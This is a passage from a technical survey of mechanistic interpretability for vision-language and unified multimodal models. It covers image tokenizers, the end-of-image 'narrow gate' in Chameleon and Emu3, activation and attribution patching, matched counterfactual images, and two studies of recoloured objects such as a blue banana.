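Meta's Chameleon and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's Emu3 turn a picture into discrete codes. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Studying Image Tokenizers as Visual Languages in Unified Multimodal Models*, describe the usual procedure. A small network converts the picture into a grid of vectors. The tokenizer then compares each vector f with a learned list of vectors, the codebook, and keeps only the number of the closest entry:

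code = the k that minimises |f − z(k)|²

Suppose the patch's vector f is (2, 1) and the codebook contains z(17) = (2, 0), z(408) = (0, 3) and z(951) = (−1, 1). The squared distances from f are 1, 8 and 9, so the patch becomes code 17. The tokenizers that Li and colleagues studied turn a 256-by-256-pixel image into 256 codes, drawn from vocabularies of 1,024 to 16,384 codes. The language model has a table entry for each code, as it does for each word. It can also output codes, which a decoder turns back into pixels.

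These models therefore have a complete list of visual units, which adapter-style models lack, but no definitions of those units. The tokenizer learns codes that help reconstruct pictures, so the same code might contribute to fur in one picture and to a carpet in another. *Analyzing The Language of Visual Tokens* (2024) found that codes mostly represent parts of objects and that code sequences have no cohesive grammar.

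A tokenizer's training objective affects how much its codes reveal about a picture. When Li and colleagues also trained a tokenizer to match pictures with captions, its codes became more closely associated with the names of objects. The language model's score on the VQAv2 questions rose from 57.2 to 61.3, although the tokenizer reconstructed pictures less accurately.

Encoder-free models that use raw patches have no codebook. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) uses a design adapted from Gemma 4 12B that makes one visual token from each 32-by-32-pixel region. Some models also generate images without codes. The model in *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) refines noise directly into pixels.

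### The narrow gate

*The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu and colleagues, 2024) examines how information about an image reaches the text in Chameleon and Emu3. It compares them with four models built on pretrained language models: LLaVA-OneVision, Pixtral, Janus and VILA-U. In all six, a special end-of-image token follows the visual tokens.

Image and text states stayed far apart in Chameleon and Emu3, the two models trained from scratch. Their cosine similarity was below 0.10 throughout Chameleon and fell to about 0 in Emu3's last layers, while in LLaVA it rose to 0.5. This could make it harder to label visual tokens with words that have similar states, a method researchers have used on adapter-style models.

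The researchers then looked for states that were similar whenever two pictures showed the same kind of animal. In Chameleon and Emu3, the end-of-image token contained information about the kind of animal after the first few layers and kept it, while the ordinary visual tokens gradually lost it after layer 10. In LLaVA, the ordinary visual tokens kept it.

To test whether the models used that token, Serra and colleagues set the attention that text positions paid to it to zero, in every head. In a separate run, they blocked attention to all the visual tokens but left the end-of-image token available. The table gives accuracy on VQAv2 and a score for how closely captions of MS-COCO photographs matched human ones:

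| Model | VQAv2: intact | End token blocked | Visual tokens blocked | Captions: intact | End token blocked | Visual tokens blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Emu3 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Pixtral | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| Janus | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
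| VILA-U | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.02 |

Blocking the end-of-image token almost eliminated Chameleon's ability to write captions but made little difference to four other models. The larger Chameleon-34B's caption score fell from 0.47 to 0.01. Emu3 depended less on this token. It lost about half its caption score, and on VQAv2 it did worse without the visual tokens than without the end-of-image token.

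Blocking attention can also do damage unrelated to lost information. In Chameleon-7B, the last visual token held almost no information about the kind of animal, but blocking it lowered the caption score from 0.48 to 0.32. That token receives 66 to 86% of the text's attention to the image in the middle and late layers, so blocking it may disrupt the attention heads. The zero scores for LLaVA and Janus on VQAv2 may also reflect such disruption, because a model that couldn't see the picture should still guess some answers correctly.

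The replacement experiment avoids this problem because the text can still attend to every position. Serra and colleagues chose ten pairs of animals, such as a flamingo and a great grey owl, with 100 photographs of each animal. They gave the model a photograph of one animal with the prompt "This animal is a". At one layer, they replaced the end-of-image token's state with its state from a photograph of the other animal in the pair. At the best layers, the other animal became more probable than the pictured one in about 90% of cases in Chameleon and 75% in Emu3. In LLaVA, the replacement had no measurable effect.

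The researchers also compared all the next-word probabilities with those from the donor run. They took the smaller of the two probabilities for each word and added these up, so a total of 1 means the distributions are identical. The total peaked at 0.86 in both Chameleon models and 0.70 in Emu3.

### One vector for the whole picture

Patching is much easier when a model has a gate, a single token through which image information reaches the text. Emu3 has 32 layers and uses 1,024 visual tokens for a picture, so there are 32,768 places to test among the visual tokens but only 32 at the end-of-image token. Patching a single token also avoids having to find every visual token where an object has left traces.

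But the replacement changes everything the token encodes. A flamingo token's state may encode the water, the pink colour and the pose as well as the species, and the experiment can't separate them. Serra and colleagues describe their control as fine-grained, yet they tested only swaps between very different animals. A researcher who wanted to change only the bird's colour would still have to find a direction or feature for colour within a vector of 4,096 numbers.

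The end-of-image token also comes before the question, so its summary of the picture can't depend on what the user asks. This might be why Emu3 relies more on the other visual tokens for VQAv2, where a question can concern a small detail, than for captions. Replacing the token's state with one from a picture that differs only in such a detail would test this.

### Whether early fusion creates the gate

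Serra and colleagues suggest three causes that may act together: training from scratch on images and text, learning to generate images as well as text, and using codes that record low-level visual detail. Generating images isn't enough to produce a gate, because Janus and VILA-U generate images without one. The other two causes are hard to separate because Chameleon and Emu3 share both. The researchers had also fine-tuned Emu3, because its developers had released separate versions for understanding and generating images.

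Training can change how much a model relies on the gate, even when the architecture stays the same. When the researchers fine-tuned Chameleon and Emu3 on 15,000 examples with the end-of-image token hidden from the text, the models learned to send image information through other tokens. Blocking the end-of-image token then did much less damage. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples left the gate in place. A researcher who finds a gate in one version of a model should therefore check for it again after further training.

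### Where a model does its visual processing

Newer designs differ in how much of the network they reserve for images. Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, describe them by their *fusion boundary*, the first layer in which visual and text tokens can interact. They trained several designs from scratch on the same data and with the same total compute:

| Design | Example | Where researchers could read visual states |
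|---|---|---|
| Encoder trained separately | Gemma 3 | At the encoder's output |
| Encoder trained with the language model | Kimi K3 | At the encoder's output |
| Vision-only modules in the first layers | Experimental models | Approximately, after the last of those layers |
| No capacity reserved for vision | Gemma 4 12B | No clear place after the initial patch embedding |

The third column is an inference from the designs, because Brown and colleagues studied performance, not interpretability. They found that an encoder trained jointly did as well as one trained separately. With a 1.7-billion-parameter language model, the joint encoder averaged 44.4% on visual questions and the encoder-free design averaged 39.0%. Enlarging the encoder-free model's shared layers by 0.4 billion parameters, the size of the encoder, did not help.

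Putting those parameters into vision-only modules in layers 1 to 8 gave 45.0%, but putting them in the last eight layers gave only 35.1%. In the simplest version, the modules add a second MLP, ΔF, beside the shared one, F:

new state = h + F(h) + m · ΔF(h)

Here m is 1 for a visual token and 0 for a text token, and the formula omits a rescaling step. A researcher could switch off ΔF without changing the results for text-only prompts. The visual tokens changed mostly within the first eight layers, so layer 8 would be a reasonable place to read them. In the encoder-free model, visual tokens kept changing in layers 4 to 13, which they share with text tokens.

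Even without an encoder, visual tokens that come before the question can't attend to it, so their states still depend only on the picture and any earlier text. The difference is that text positions can use those states at every layer. A direct test of why Gemma 3 missed the sixth finger would rely on the encoder's output, but an encoder-free model has no equivalent point where visual processing has finished before answering begins.

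It isn't clear whether models with an encoder or encoder-free models will prevail. Brown and colleagues estimate that encoder-free models need about three times the compute to match those with an encoder, though they tested only models up to 6.4 billion parameters. Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling as an encoder-free model, then gave its successor, Inkling 2 Small, a 292-million-parameter encoder. But *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* reports that large encoder-free models, including Gemma 4 12B, learn to use the layout of a picture.

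### When the answer is a picture

Most patching experiments so far have measured the score of an answer word such as "cat". A generated picture of a cat has no single code that stands for the answer, and two good pictures may have few codes in common, so researchers have to judge the finished picture, usually with another model.

Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, tested steering vectors in UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid, which generate both text and image codes with the same weights. To make a vector for happiness, they averaged the difference between the model's states across 100 matched pairs. The pairs were either sentences ("a person is happy" and "a person is sad") or AI-generated pictures edited to look happier and sadder. They then added the vector while the model was generating text or a picture. They used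 a judge model to compare the steered and unsteered outputs, presented in random order, and pick the one that showed more of the concept.

Vectors derived from text also worked on pictures, and vice versa. Averaged over eight concepts, text vectors had 1.04 times the effect on pictures that picture vectors had, and picture vectors had 0.68 times the effect on text that text vectors had. The first ratio makes text vectors look more effective than they were, because picture vectors were weak even on pictures in Emu3.5 and Liquid. Emotion transferred well in both directions (0.95), but left and right hardly transferred (0.08 and 0.01). A vector for formal language also made the people in UniAR's pictures dress more formally.

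Image and text states that are far apart may still represent some of the same concepts. In UniAR's middle layers, the average state for happy pictures was more than ten times closer to the average for sad pictures than to the average for happy sentences. Yet the direction from sad to happy was similar for pictures and sentences, with a cosine similarity of 0.47. The image and text states that Serra and colleagues found far apart in Chameleon could also share directions, but Zeng and colleagues did not test that model.

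Changing what a model writes may not change the pictures it generates. In *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) edited models' weights so that they would state a falsehood, such as that apples are blue, then asked for a picture without mentioning the edited fact. With the combination of model and editing method that worked best for pictures, 76.3% of the edits succeeded in text but only 18.5% appeared in the picture. For another model, Ovis-U1, the best picture result rose from 9.7% to 28.3% when the edited model was asked to reason in writing before generating the picture. The models in this study pass the language model's states to a separate image generator, where the change may be too weak to have much effect. Zeng and colleagues avoided that step by steering the image tokens directly.

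Image generation also provides a new way to read internal states. In *The Elephant in the Question*, Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro (2026) take the state of one text token, rescale it to suit another layer, and insert it in place of "thing" in the request "a photo of a thing". The model then generates three images from the altered request. Three judge models name the main subject of each image, and the state counts as readable if at least two judges name the right subject in at least two of the images.

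One question was "On which continent does the biggest land animal live?" The models answered "Africa" without mentioning elephants, but drawings made from their internal states at the word "animal" showed an elephant. Across 16 such questions, for each of the five models, drawings from the state at the description's last word showed the unnamed object in at least two thirds of the questions the model had answered correctly. Converting the same states into words put the object among the ten most likely words in at most four questions per model.

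On new questions, three of the models drew the right object in 10 of 35, 15 of 30 and 8 of 39 cases. Drawing the word alone, without its state, succeeded only 3% of the time, so the generator's default pictures can't explain the results. Braun and colleagues caution that a failed drawing doesn't prove the information is missing from the state.

A successful drawing doesn't prove that the model uses the information when it answers in text, either. To test this, the researchers trained models to draw the right outcome of stories about changing objects, such as bread in a toaster. Show-o2's accuracy on text questions about those stories rose from 36.3% to 49.6%, compared with 34.6% after training on pictures of the wrong outcome. In HunyuanImage-3.0, the right pictures raised accuracy from 40.0% to 50.8%, but the wrong ones also raised it to 47.5%. Most of that model's improvement may therefore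 have come from the extra training, whatever the pictures showed.

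## Removing an image's information without breaking the model

Activation patching needs two inputs that differ only in the fact under study. Researchers can usually make such a pair of sentences by changing a name. Replacing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "The Colosseum is in" changes the right answer from Paris to Rome but keeps the grammar and the kind of question the same. It is much harder to change a single fact in a photograph.

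Suppose a researcher wants to find where a VLM stores the identity of an animal. The first picture shows a puppy lying on grass, and the question is "Is this a puppy or a goat?" There are three common ways to make the second picture:

| Second picture | What happens to the puppy | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| The same photograph with random noise | It becomes hard to recognise | The grass and the pose also become harder to recognise, the input may resemble no real photograph, and "goat" is no more correct than before |
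| Another photograph, of a goat lying on grass | A goat takes its place | The animal's size and position, the background, the lighting and the camera angle |
| The same photograph with a goat painted in by an image editor | A goat takes its place | The outline and shadow, and anything the editor alters by mistake |

Some of these side effects do little harm. If the measure is the logit difference between "puppy" and "goat", a change in lighting affects the result only if it makes one animal more likely relative to the other. Averaging over hundreds of pairs also cancels out accidental differences, but not systematic ones. If most goats in a dataset stand in farmyards, a patching experiment may find the components that detect farmyards.

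### Starting with noise

Noise is the easiest option because it needs no second photograph. Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*, used it in the first causal-tracing tool for a VLM. Their model was BLIP, in which a question encoder reads the picture through cross-attention and a decoder then writes the answer. They multiplied all 577 vectors that describe the picture by random noise and restored one clean state at a time. They then measured how much of the right answer's lost probability came back:

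recovery = (p(restored) − p(noisy)) / (p(clean) − p(noisy))

Palit and colleagues tried noise strengths from 0.1 to 30 and chose 5, so that restoring the answer was neither trivial nor impossible. On 200 questions about colour, restoration had a clear effect only in the last of the question encoder's 12 layers and in the last three layers of the decoder. They suggested that BLIP might process the image and the question separately until the end, or that its last layers might override the earlier ones.

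The noise itself could also have produced this pattern. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared noise with word swaps in text models and found that the two methods often identified different components. On normal Mary-and-John sentences, the name-mover heads in GPT-2 gave 58% of their attention to the right name. Swapping the names reversed their roles but preserved this attention pattern. With noise, the heads gave 26% of their attention to one name and 21% to the other, so the noise had disrupted their normal operation as well as removing information.

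The disruption also made repairs less effective. When the researchers restored the S-inhibition heads, which normally direct the name movers away from the repeated name, the logit difference recovered fully after a swap (1.04, where 1 is full recovery) but only about half after noise (0.49). Zhang and Nanda recommend swaps wherever possible, though they don't call results from noise false. They also prefer the logit difference to probability, because a probability can't fall below zero. If the corruption has cut the right answer's probability to 3%, restoring a component that works against that answer can lower it by at most three percentage points, which is easy to miss.

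Some researchers still use noise on pictures, for example to look for components involved in hallucination.

### Matching real photographs

Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024), in *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, wanted an equivalent of the name swap for pictures. Their method, NOTICE, pairs real photographs whose labels differ in one respect. They used three datasets:

- **SVO-Probes** labels each photograph with a subject, a verb and an object, so "puppy, lying, grass" can be paired with "goat, lying, grass".
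- **MIT-States** shows objects in different states, such as a modern building and an ancient one.
- **Facial Expressions** contains small greyscale photographs of faces, labelled with emotions such as happiness and anger.

Each photograph came with a two-option question, such as "Is this person feeling happy or angry?" The researchers tested BLIP and LLaVA-1.5-7B. For each task, they selected 500 questions that BLIP had answered correctly, with the right option first in half of them. BLIP had answered only 16.1% of the SVO-Probes questions correctly, partly because answers had to match exactly, including capitalization and verb form. Some selection was necessary because patching can't restore a right answer that the model never gives, but the SVO-Probes results describe only the minority of questions that BLIP answered correctly.

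The MLP blocks in the early and middle layers had large effects with matched photographs, whereas with noise only the last layer stood out, much as in the earlier BLIP study. Golovanevsky and colleagues conclude that matched photographs are more reliable, partly because the middle layers are also important in text models. BLIP need not work like a text model, but their test with edited pictures gives better support. When they used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make the second picture, the pattern closely resembled the one from real pairs, even though the two methods change the content in quite different ways.

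The researchers then patched one attention head at a time and looked for "universal" heads, whose effects were at least two standard deviations above the average in every task. BLIP had three:

| Head | Where its attention went | When it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 3, head 0 | From a word to the matching object, or from an emotion to the mouth | When either the picture or the question changed |
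| Layer 5, head 3 | Away from the object or, for faces, away from outlier patches | When the picture changed |
| Layer 0, head 11 | Away from outlier patches | When the question changed |

Outlier patches are uninformative parts of the image that receive very high attention on average. In LLaVA, the heads that mattered for both kinds of change all directed attention away from these patches. The paper lists seven such heads in its main text but six in its appendix. None of them linked a word to its object, so Golovanevsky and colleagues concluded that cross-attention, unlike self-attention, connects words with parts of the image.

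That conclusion is too broad. The researchers examined LLaVA's heads at only two places in the prompt, the right answer word and the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Qwen3-VL also relies on self-attention, and Gandikota and colleagues found heads in it that match a requested shape to its place in the picture. NOTICE also assigned roles to the heads based on attention maps. Patching showed that the heads affect the answer, but not that they do so by finding or avoiding objects.

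### Editing one photograph

The Stable Diffusion edits in NOTICE kept part of the original photograph and repainted the rest from a short description. Simple words such as "grass" produced better edits than words such as "meadow", and the generator sometimes added extra fingers to a hand.

Newer image editing models make this approach more practical. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) used Qwen-Image-3.0 to create training data and completed 4,396 of 5,079 attempted edits in about 17 hours for roughly 643 yuan. Its instructions for choosing an edit would also suit patching. Each edit had to change one object or attribute so that one of the wrong answers became clearly true and the original answer clearly false, and it had to avoid tiny details and changes of camera angle.

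An edit may make the intended change but also alter other parts of the image. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) describes an automatic check for this, applied to edits from FLUX.2 and Gemini Image. Other models outline the region that should change, and the edit passes only if the image changes enough inside the outline and very little outside it.

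Even a precise edit is of little use for patching if the model gives the same answer to both pictures, because there is then little difference to restore. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) introduced PriVE-Bench, a benchmark of original and altered pictures from several domains. Models sometimes failed to detect the change even when they received both versions. Salazar and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping only pairs in which the model answered correctly for both images. They made pairs from natural photographs by flipping them horizontally, which introduces no editing mistakes but only works for questions about left and right. Rudman, in *Foundations in Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability*, describes another dataset, in which familiar objects have altered properties, such as a different colour.

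A researcher can also weaken an object without replacing it. Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) did this in *Believing Is Seeing*, testing eleven models on pictures that contradict expectations, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. They blurred the object, turned it grey or added noise to it, and compared the effect with that of making the same edits to the rest of the picture. In ten of the models, all three edits reduced the score for "eagle" relative to "parrot" more when applied to the object. Turning the object grey also changed the score difference much more than turning an equally large area elsewhere grey, which changed it by at most 0.13 logits. Any study that edits pictures could use this equal-area control to check that its result doesn't just reflect how much of the picture changed.

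Vankadaru and DuTell also found that a model may receive little of the noise added to a picture. Three of the models they tested shrink every picture to 336 or 224 pixels across, which removes most of the blur or noise from a full-size photograph. When they degraded the full-size pictures, the estimated effect of image clarity on these models' answers was close to zero (0.06, 0.07 and −0.01). When they degraded the pictures after shrinking them, the effect rose to 0.31, 0.31 and 0.33. A reported noise level is therefore hard to interpret without the size of the image it was applied to.

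### States the model would not normally produce

Even when the two pictures are well matched, patching combines some of the model's states from the goat picture with the rest from the puppy picture, a mixture that may never occur otherwise. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show how an intervention that creates such unusual states can produce the expected answer by a route the model never normally uses.

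In their example, three units read a state h made of four numbers. The sum of the units is the score, and a score above zero means "puppy" (the animals replace the paper's abstract classes):

unit 1 = ReLU(0.75·h₁ + 0.25·h₂ + 0.5·h₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network normally produces two puppy states and two goat states. The average puppy state minus the average goat state is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding this difference to a goat state should turn the answer into "puppy":

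| State | h | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First puppy | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second puppy | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| First goat | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second goat | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First goat plus the difference | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The answer changes to "puppy", but the whole score comes from unit 3, which is inactive for every normal puppy. A researcher who looked only at the answer would think the intervention had reproduced the network's usual way of recognising puppies.

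Grant and colleagues found that several common interventions on real language models, including adding average differences and replacing states with SAE reconstructions, produced states outside the normal range. This doesn't automatically invalidate the results, because the unusual part of a state may not affect later layers. How much it matters also depends on the claim being made, since a steering vector that works through an unusual mechanism still steers the model.

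Researchers can't directly observe whether an intervention in a real model has used the normal route. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, therefore planted hidden routes in four text models with up to 7 billion parameters. The routes were inactive on every test prompt, but an intervention could activate them. The researchers then switched the routes off and repeated the measurement to identify which of 1.4 million interventions depended on them.

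An obvious safeguard is to check how far a patched state lies from normal ones. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) flags states beyond a set distance, using a measure that accounts for how a state's dimensions usually vary together. Liu and Chen found such distances unreliable for separating misleading successes from genuine ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the kind of distance used in *reward-lens* scored between 0.28 and 0.82, depending on the model, task and type of hidden route. Two other distance measures scored 0.21 to 0.46 on a pronoun task, because the misleading successes were closer to normal states than the genuine ones were.

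Looking at later layers worked better. The researchers kept each later neuron within the range it had shown in normal runs with the same answer, then checked how much of the intervention's effect disappeared. This test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the hidden route pushed individual neurons outside their normal ranges, but it was much less reliable when only the combination of their values was unusual.

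By the same test, standard interventions seem fairly safe in the unmodified models. At most 0.8% of their successes relied on neurons outside the normal range, and none of the successes from replacing a whole state did. The main exception was a trained search for a direction that would change the answer, with the most obvious candidates excluded. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of that search's successes on subject-verb agreement looked suspicious. The true rates could be higher, because the test detected at most 2.6% of the misleading successes that used planted routes with normal neuron values.

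This evidence favours patching whole states between matched inputs over using directions found by training, but it comes entirely from short sentences. Patching one visual token can leave a token from a goat image among dozens from a puppy image, which may be less like the model's normal input than a sentence with one state replaced.

### When the gradient is a poor guide

Attribution patching avoids most of these runs by estimating their effects from gradients, but its estimates assume that the score follows a straight line. Suppose the score actually depends on a component's activity a through this invented curve, which rises quickly and then levels off:

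m(a) = 6a / (2 + a)

At a = 0, the gradient is 3. If patching raises a to 1, attribution patching predicts an increase of 3, but the real increase is only 2. A second-order correction adds half the curvature times the square of the change. The curvature at a = 0 is −3, so the corrected estimate is 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. Dividing the change into smaller steps and recalculating the gradient and curvature at each one improves the estimate further:

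| Change in a | Real effect | Attribution patching | One correction | Corrections in steps of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.89 |
| 0 to 2 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 2.87 |

With the larger change, a single correction overcorrects so much that the component seems to have no effect. Attribution patching can also underestimate an effect. If the change is from 2 back to 0, the starting gradient is only 0.75, so the estimate is −1.5 when the real effect is −3.

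*When Attribution Patching Lies* tested these corrections on text models with up to 9 billion parameters. The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest real effects, as a percentage of the range of real effects:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Mary and John | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Mary and John | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
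| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Pythia-410M, Mary and John | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

Errors of this size can cause a researcher to overlook an important component. One attention head in GPT-2 had the seventh-largest real effect, but attribution patching ranked it 27th, and the correction moved it up to 12th. In Pythia-410M, the changes were so large that a single correction overshot and made the estimates worse. On factual recall, most of the error remained even after five steps.

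Most of the curvature came from how later parts of the network responded to the change, so inspecting the component alone would not reveal the problem. The researchers instead compared the size of the correction with that of the original estimate. In the invented example, this ratio is 0.5 for the smaller change and 1 for the larger one. A high ratio suggests that the estimate may be wrong. In GPT-2, correcting only the components with high ratios achieved 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation.

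Even a perfect estimate would miss information spread over many visual tokens, because patching any one of them has almost no effect.

### When the answer is a movement

A logit difference requires the model to choose between words, but a vision-language-action model receives camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movement. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) applied patching to two such models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7.

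Both models start with random noise and gradually turn it into a movement. During training, the noise x₀ is mixed with a demonstrated movement x₁, and the model must predict the direction from one to the other, x₁ − x₀. The loss measures the error:

loss = |predicted direction − (x₁ − x₀)|²

Wulff and Cangelosi measured how much this loss changed when they changed only the instruction. They took 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations of ten tasks and kept the camera images the same. They replaced a word with a synonym or a more general word, reversed a direction, named an object that wasn't in the scene, or deleted the instruction.

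According to attribution patching, reversing directions had the largest effects in the early layers of both models. Naming an absent object had much less effect. In GR00T N1.7, it had about as little effect as using a synonym.

These estimates correlated strongly with the effects measured by exact patching in GR00T N1.7 (0.946) but barely in π0.5 (0.089). When the researchers reversed directions in π0.5, attribution patching predicted almost no effect in four layers where exact patching measured clearly negative effects. Researchers therefore need to check attribution patching against exact patching in each new model.

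The loss is also harder to interpret than a logit difference, because the demonstration always follows the original instruction. If "left" is changed to "right" in the instruction, a robot that correctly moves right departs from the demonstration and may get a higher loss, but so may one that misinterprets the new instruction. Wulff and Cangelosi acknowledge that their results show only that instructions influence movement, not that the models interpret them correctly. They suggest comparing the output with a movement that fits the new instruction, or letting the robot attempt the whole task. With demonstrations of both movements from the same starting position, a researcher could subtract one loss from the other, much as a logit difference compares two words.

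They also propose changing the camera images, which would again require finding a suitable second picture. Their data has two views of each moment, one of the table and one from the robot's wrist, so an edit that replaced a cup would have to show the same new cup correctly from both angles.

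## The blue banana: two experiments on sight against memory

Recolouring an object changes less of a photograph than most edits do, because the outline, shadow and background can stay the same. If the object has a well-known colour, the new colour also conflicts with what the model learned in training. Two studies from 2026 patched VLMs using the same set of recoloured objects, and their results seem to conflict. Replacing the last token's state almost never changed the answer in one study, but in the other it changed many answers and led the researchers to a small group of attention heads.

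### A collection of recoloured objects

Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) built the dataset, Visual CounterFact, in *Pixels Versus Priors*. They chose objects with a typical colour, such as strawberries, and found a photograph of each on a white background. They then outlined the object with a segmentation model and changed only the hue inside the outline, which preserved the texture and shading. They used a new colour to which the model LLaVA-Next assigned a low probability for that object. This produced 575 pairs of pictures that differ in colour. Another 877 pairs reverse the relative sizes of two objects so that, for example, a fly appears bigger than a strawberry.

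The Hugging Face page for the *Visual Counterfact* dataset includes a yellow banana recoloured blue. A banana has only one correct answer from memory, but the page lists red, green and yellow as acceptable answers for an apple. When an object has several usual colours, it is less clear which one counts as the answer from memory.

Golovanevsky and colleagues asked three models about the object in a picture ("What color is this strawberry?") and about such objects in general ("What color are most strawberries?"). With recoloured pictures, the models answered 82 to 84% of the "this" questions correctly, and many of their errors were near misses such as gold for yellow. They answered only 38 to 47% of the "most" questions correctly, compared with 84 to 87% when the picture had its normal colours. The picture was therefore much more likely to override the models' memory than the reverse.

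### Changing the picture

Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, studied the less common mistake of calling a blue banana yellow when asked about the picture. They tested ten models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on 493 colour pictures. After each layer, they applied the logit lens to the last token and compared the scores for the pictured colour and the usual colour. They defined the *crossover* as the first layer where the pictured colour took a stable lead.

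For the patching experiment, they used 100 of the pictures and nine of the models. The main run showed the blue banana, the donor run showed the yellow one, and the question stayed the same. At one layer per model, they replaced the states of different groups of tokens. The table gives the average depth of the crossover as a share of the model's layers, then the number of answers out of 100 that changed from the pictured colour to the usual one:

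| Model | Crossover depth | All tokens replaced | Visual tokens only | Text tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Janus | 36% | 82 | 83 | 0 |
| LLaVA-Next | 40% | 60 | 58 | 0 |
| LLaVA-v1.5 7B | 42% | 78 | 77 | 1 |
| LLaVA-v1.5 13B | 52% | 73 | 73 | 0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 60% | 68 | 67 | 0 |
| InternVL2 8B | 66% | 63 | 51 | 1 |
| InternVL2 26B | 37% | 72 | 72 | 2 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 71% | 82 | 57 | 0 |
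| Qwen2-VL 72B | 57% | 84 | 84 | 0 |

Replacing only the last token's state changed 0 to 1% of answers in this way. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that last-token patching, a standard technique for text models, fails in VLMs because visual information is spread across many tokens. They also conclude that a model that calls a blue banana yellow has encoded the blue but not used it in its answer.

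### Changing the question

Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, showed the blue banana in both runs but changed the question, asking "What color is this banana here?" in one and "What color is a banana usually?" in the other. They studied five models with 3 to 10 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-NeXT and PaliGemma 2 families. For each model, they kept only the pictures for which it answered both questions correctly, which left between 73 and 212 of the 467 because the "usually" question was hard.

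This time, patching the last token changed the models' answers. In the 28-layer Qwen2.5-VL 7B, inserting the state from the "here" run into the "usually" run changed half of the answers by layer 18. The opposite swap changed half by layer 21. In the 32-layer LLaVA-NeXT, the corresponding layers were 12 and 31. In all five models, the "here" state took effect at an earlier layer than the "usually" state.

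The researchers then patched attention heads one at a time. Most had almost no effect, but 2.5 to 4.8% stood out by more than two standard deviations. In each model, 8 to 24 of these heads moved the answer towards the donor run's answer, and a smaller number moved it away. Setting the first group's outputs to zero at the last token changed 68 to 96% of the answers to the "usually" question but only 0.8 to 7.5% of the answers to the "here" question. Lietzow and colleagues infer that VLMs answer from sight by default, and that answering from memory depends on a few heads that override the picture.

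### Why last-token patching worked in only one study

The two results are compatible because the effect of last-token patching depends on the layer. Suppose the question is the same in both runs, but the donor image shows a yellow banana. At the input, the last token is identical in both runs, so replacing it changes nothing. After the final layer, the last token's state alone determines the next word, so replacing it produces the donor run's next word. The effect must appear somewhere in between, so a failure at one layer doesn't show that the method fails in VLMs generally.

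Nooralahzadeh and colleagues seem to have patched too early to see it. Their examples come from layer 12 of 32 in LLaVA-v1.5 (where the average crossover was at layer 13.5), layer 19 of 32 in InternVL2 (21.2) and layer 18 of 28 in Qwen2-VL (19.8). At those layers, the last token on average did not yet favour blue, and it could still receive the colour information from the unpatched visual tokens in later layers. The paper cites an appendix for details of the last-token results, but the appendix shows only the results of replacing every token.

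Lietzow and colleagues ran the missing comparison as a check on their main result. They kept the question the same, used the normally coloured picture as the donor and patched the last token at every layer. At least 80% of the effect built up over 7 to 16 layers, starting 52 to 76% of the way through the network. They used smaller and mostly different models, so the exact layers may not apply to the other study. But their result shows that last-token patching can work in VLMs when the donor run uses a different picture.

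The studies also concern different mistakes. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues wanted to explain why a model wrongly answers "yellow" when asked about the picture, while Lietzow and colleagues were interested in when it wrongly answers "blue" about bananas in general. Neither patching experiment corrected a mistake, though. Lietzow and colleagues excluded every picture that caused one, and every change that Nooralahzadeh and colleagues counted began with a correct answer about the blue banana.

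### What replacing every token can show

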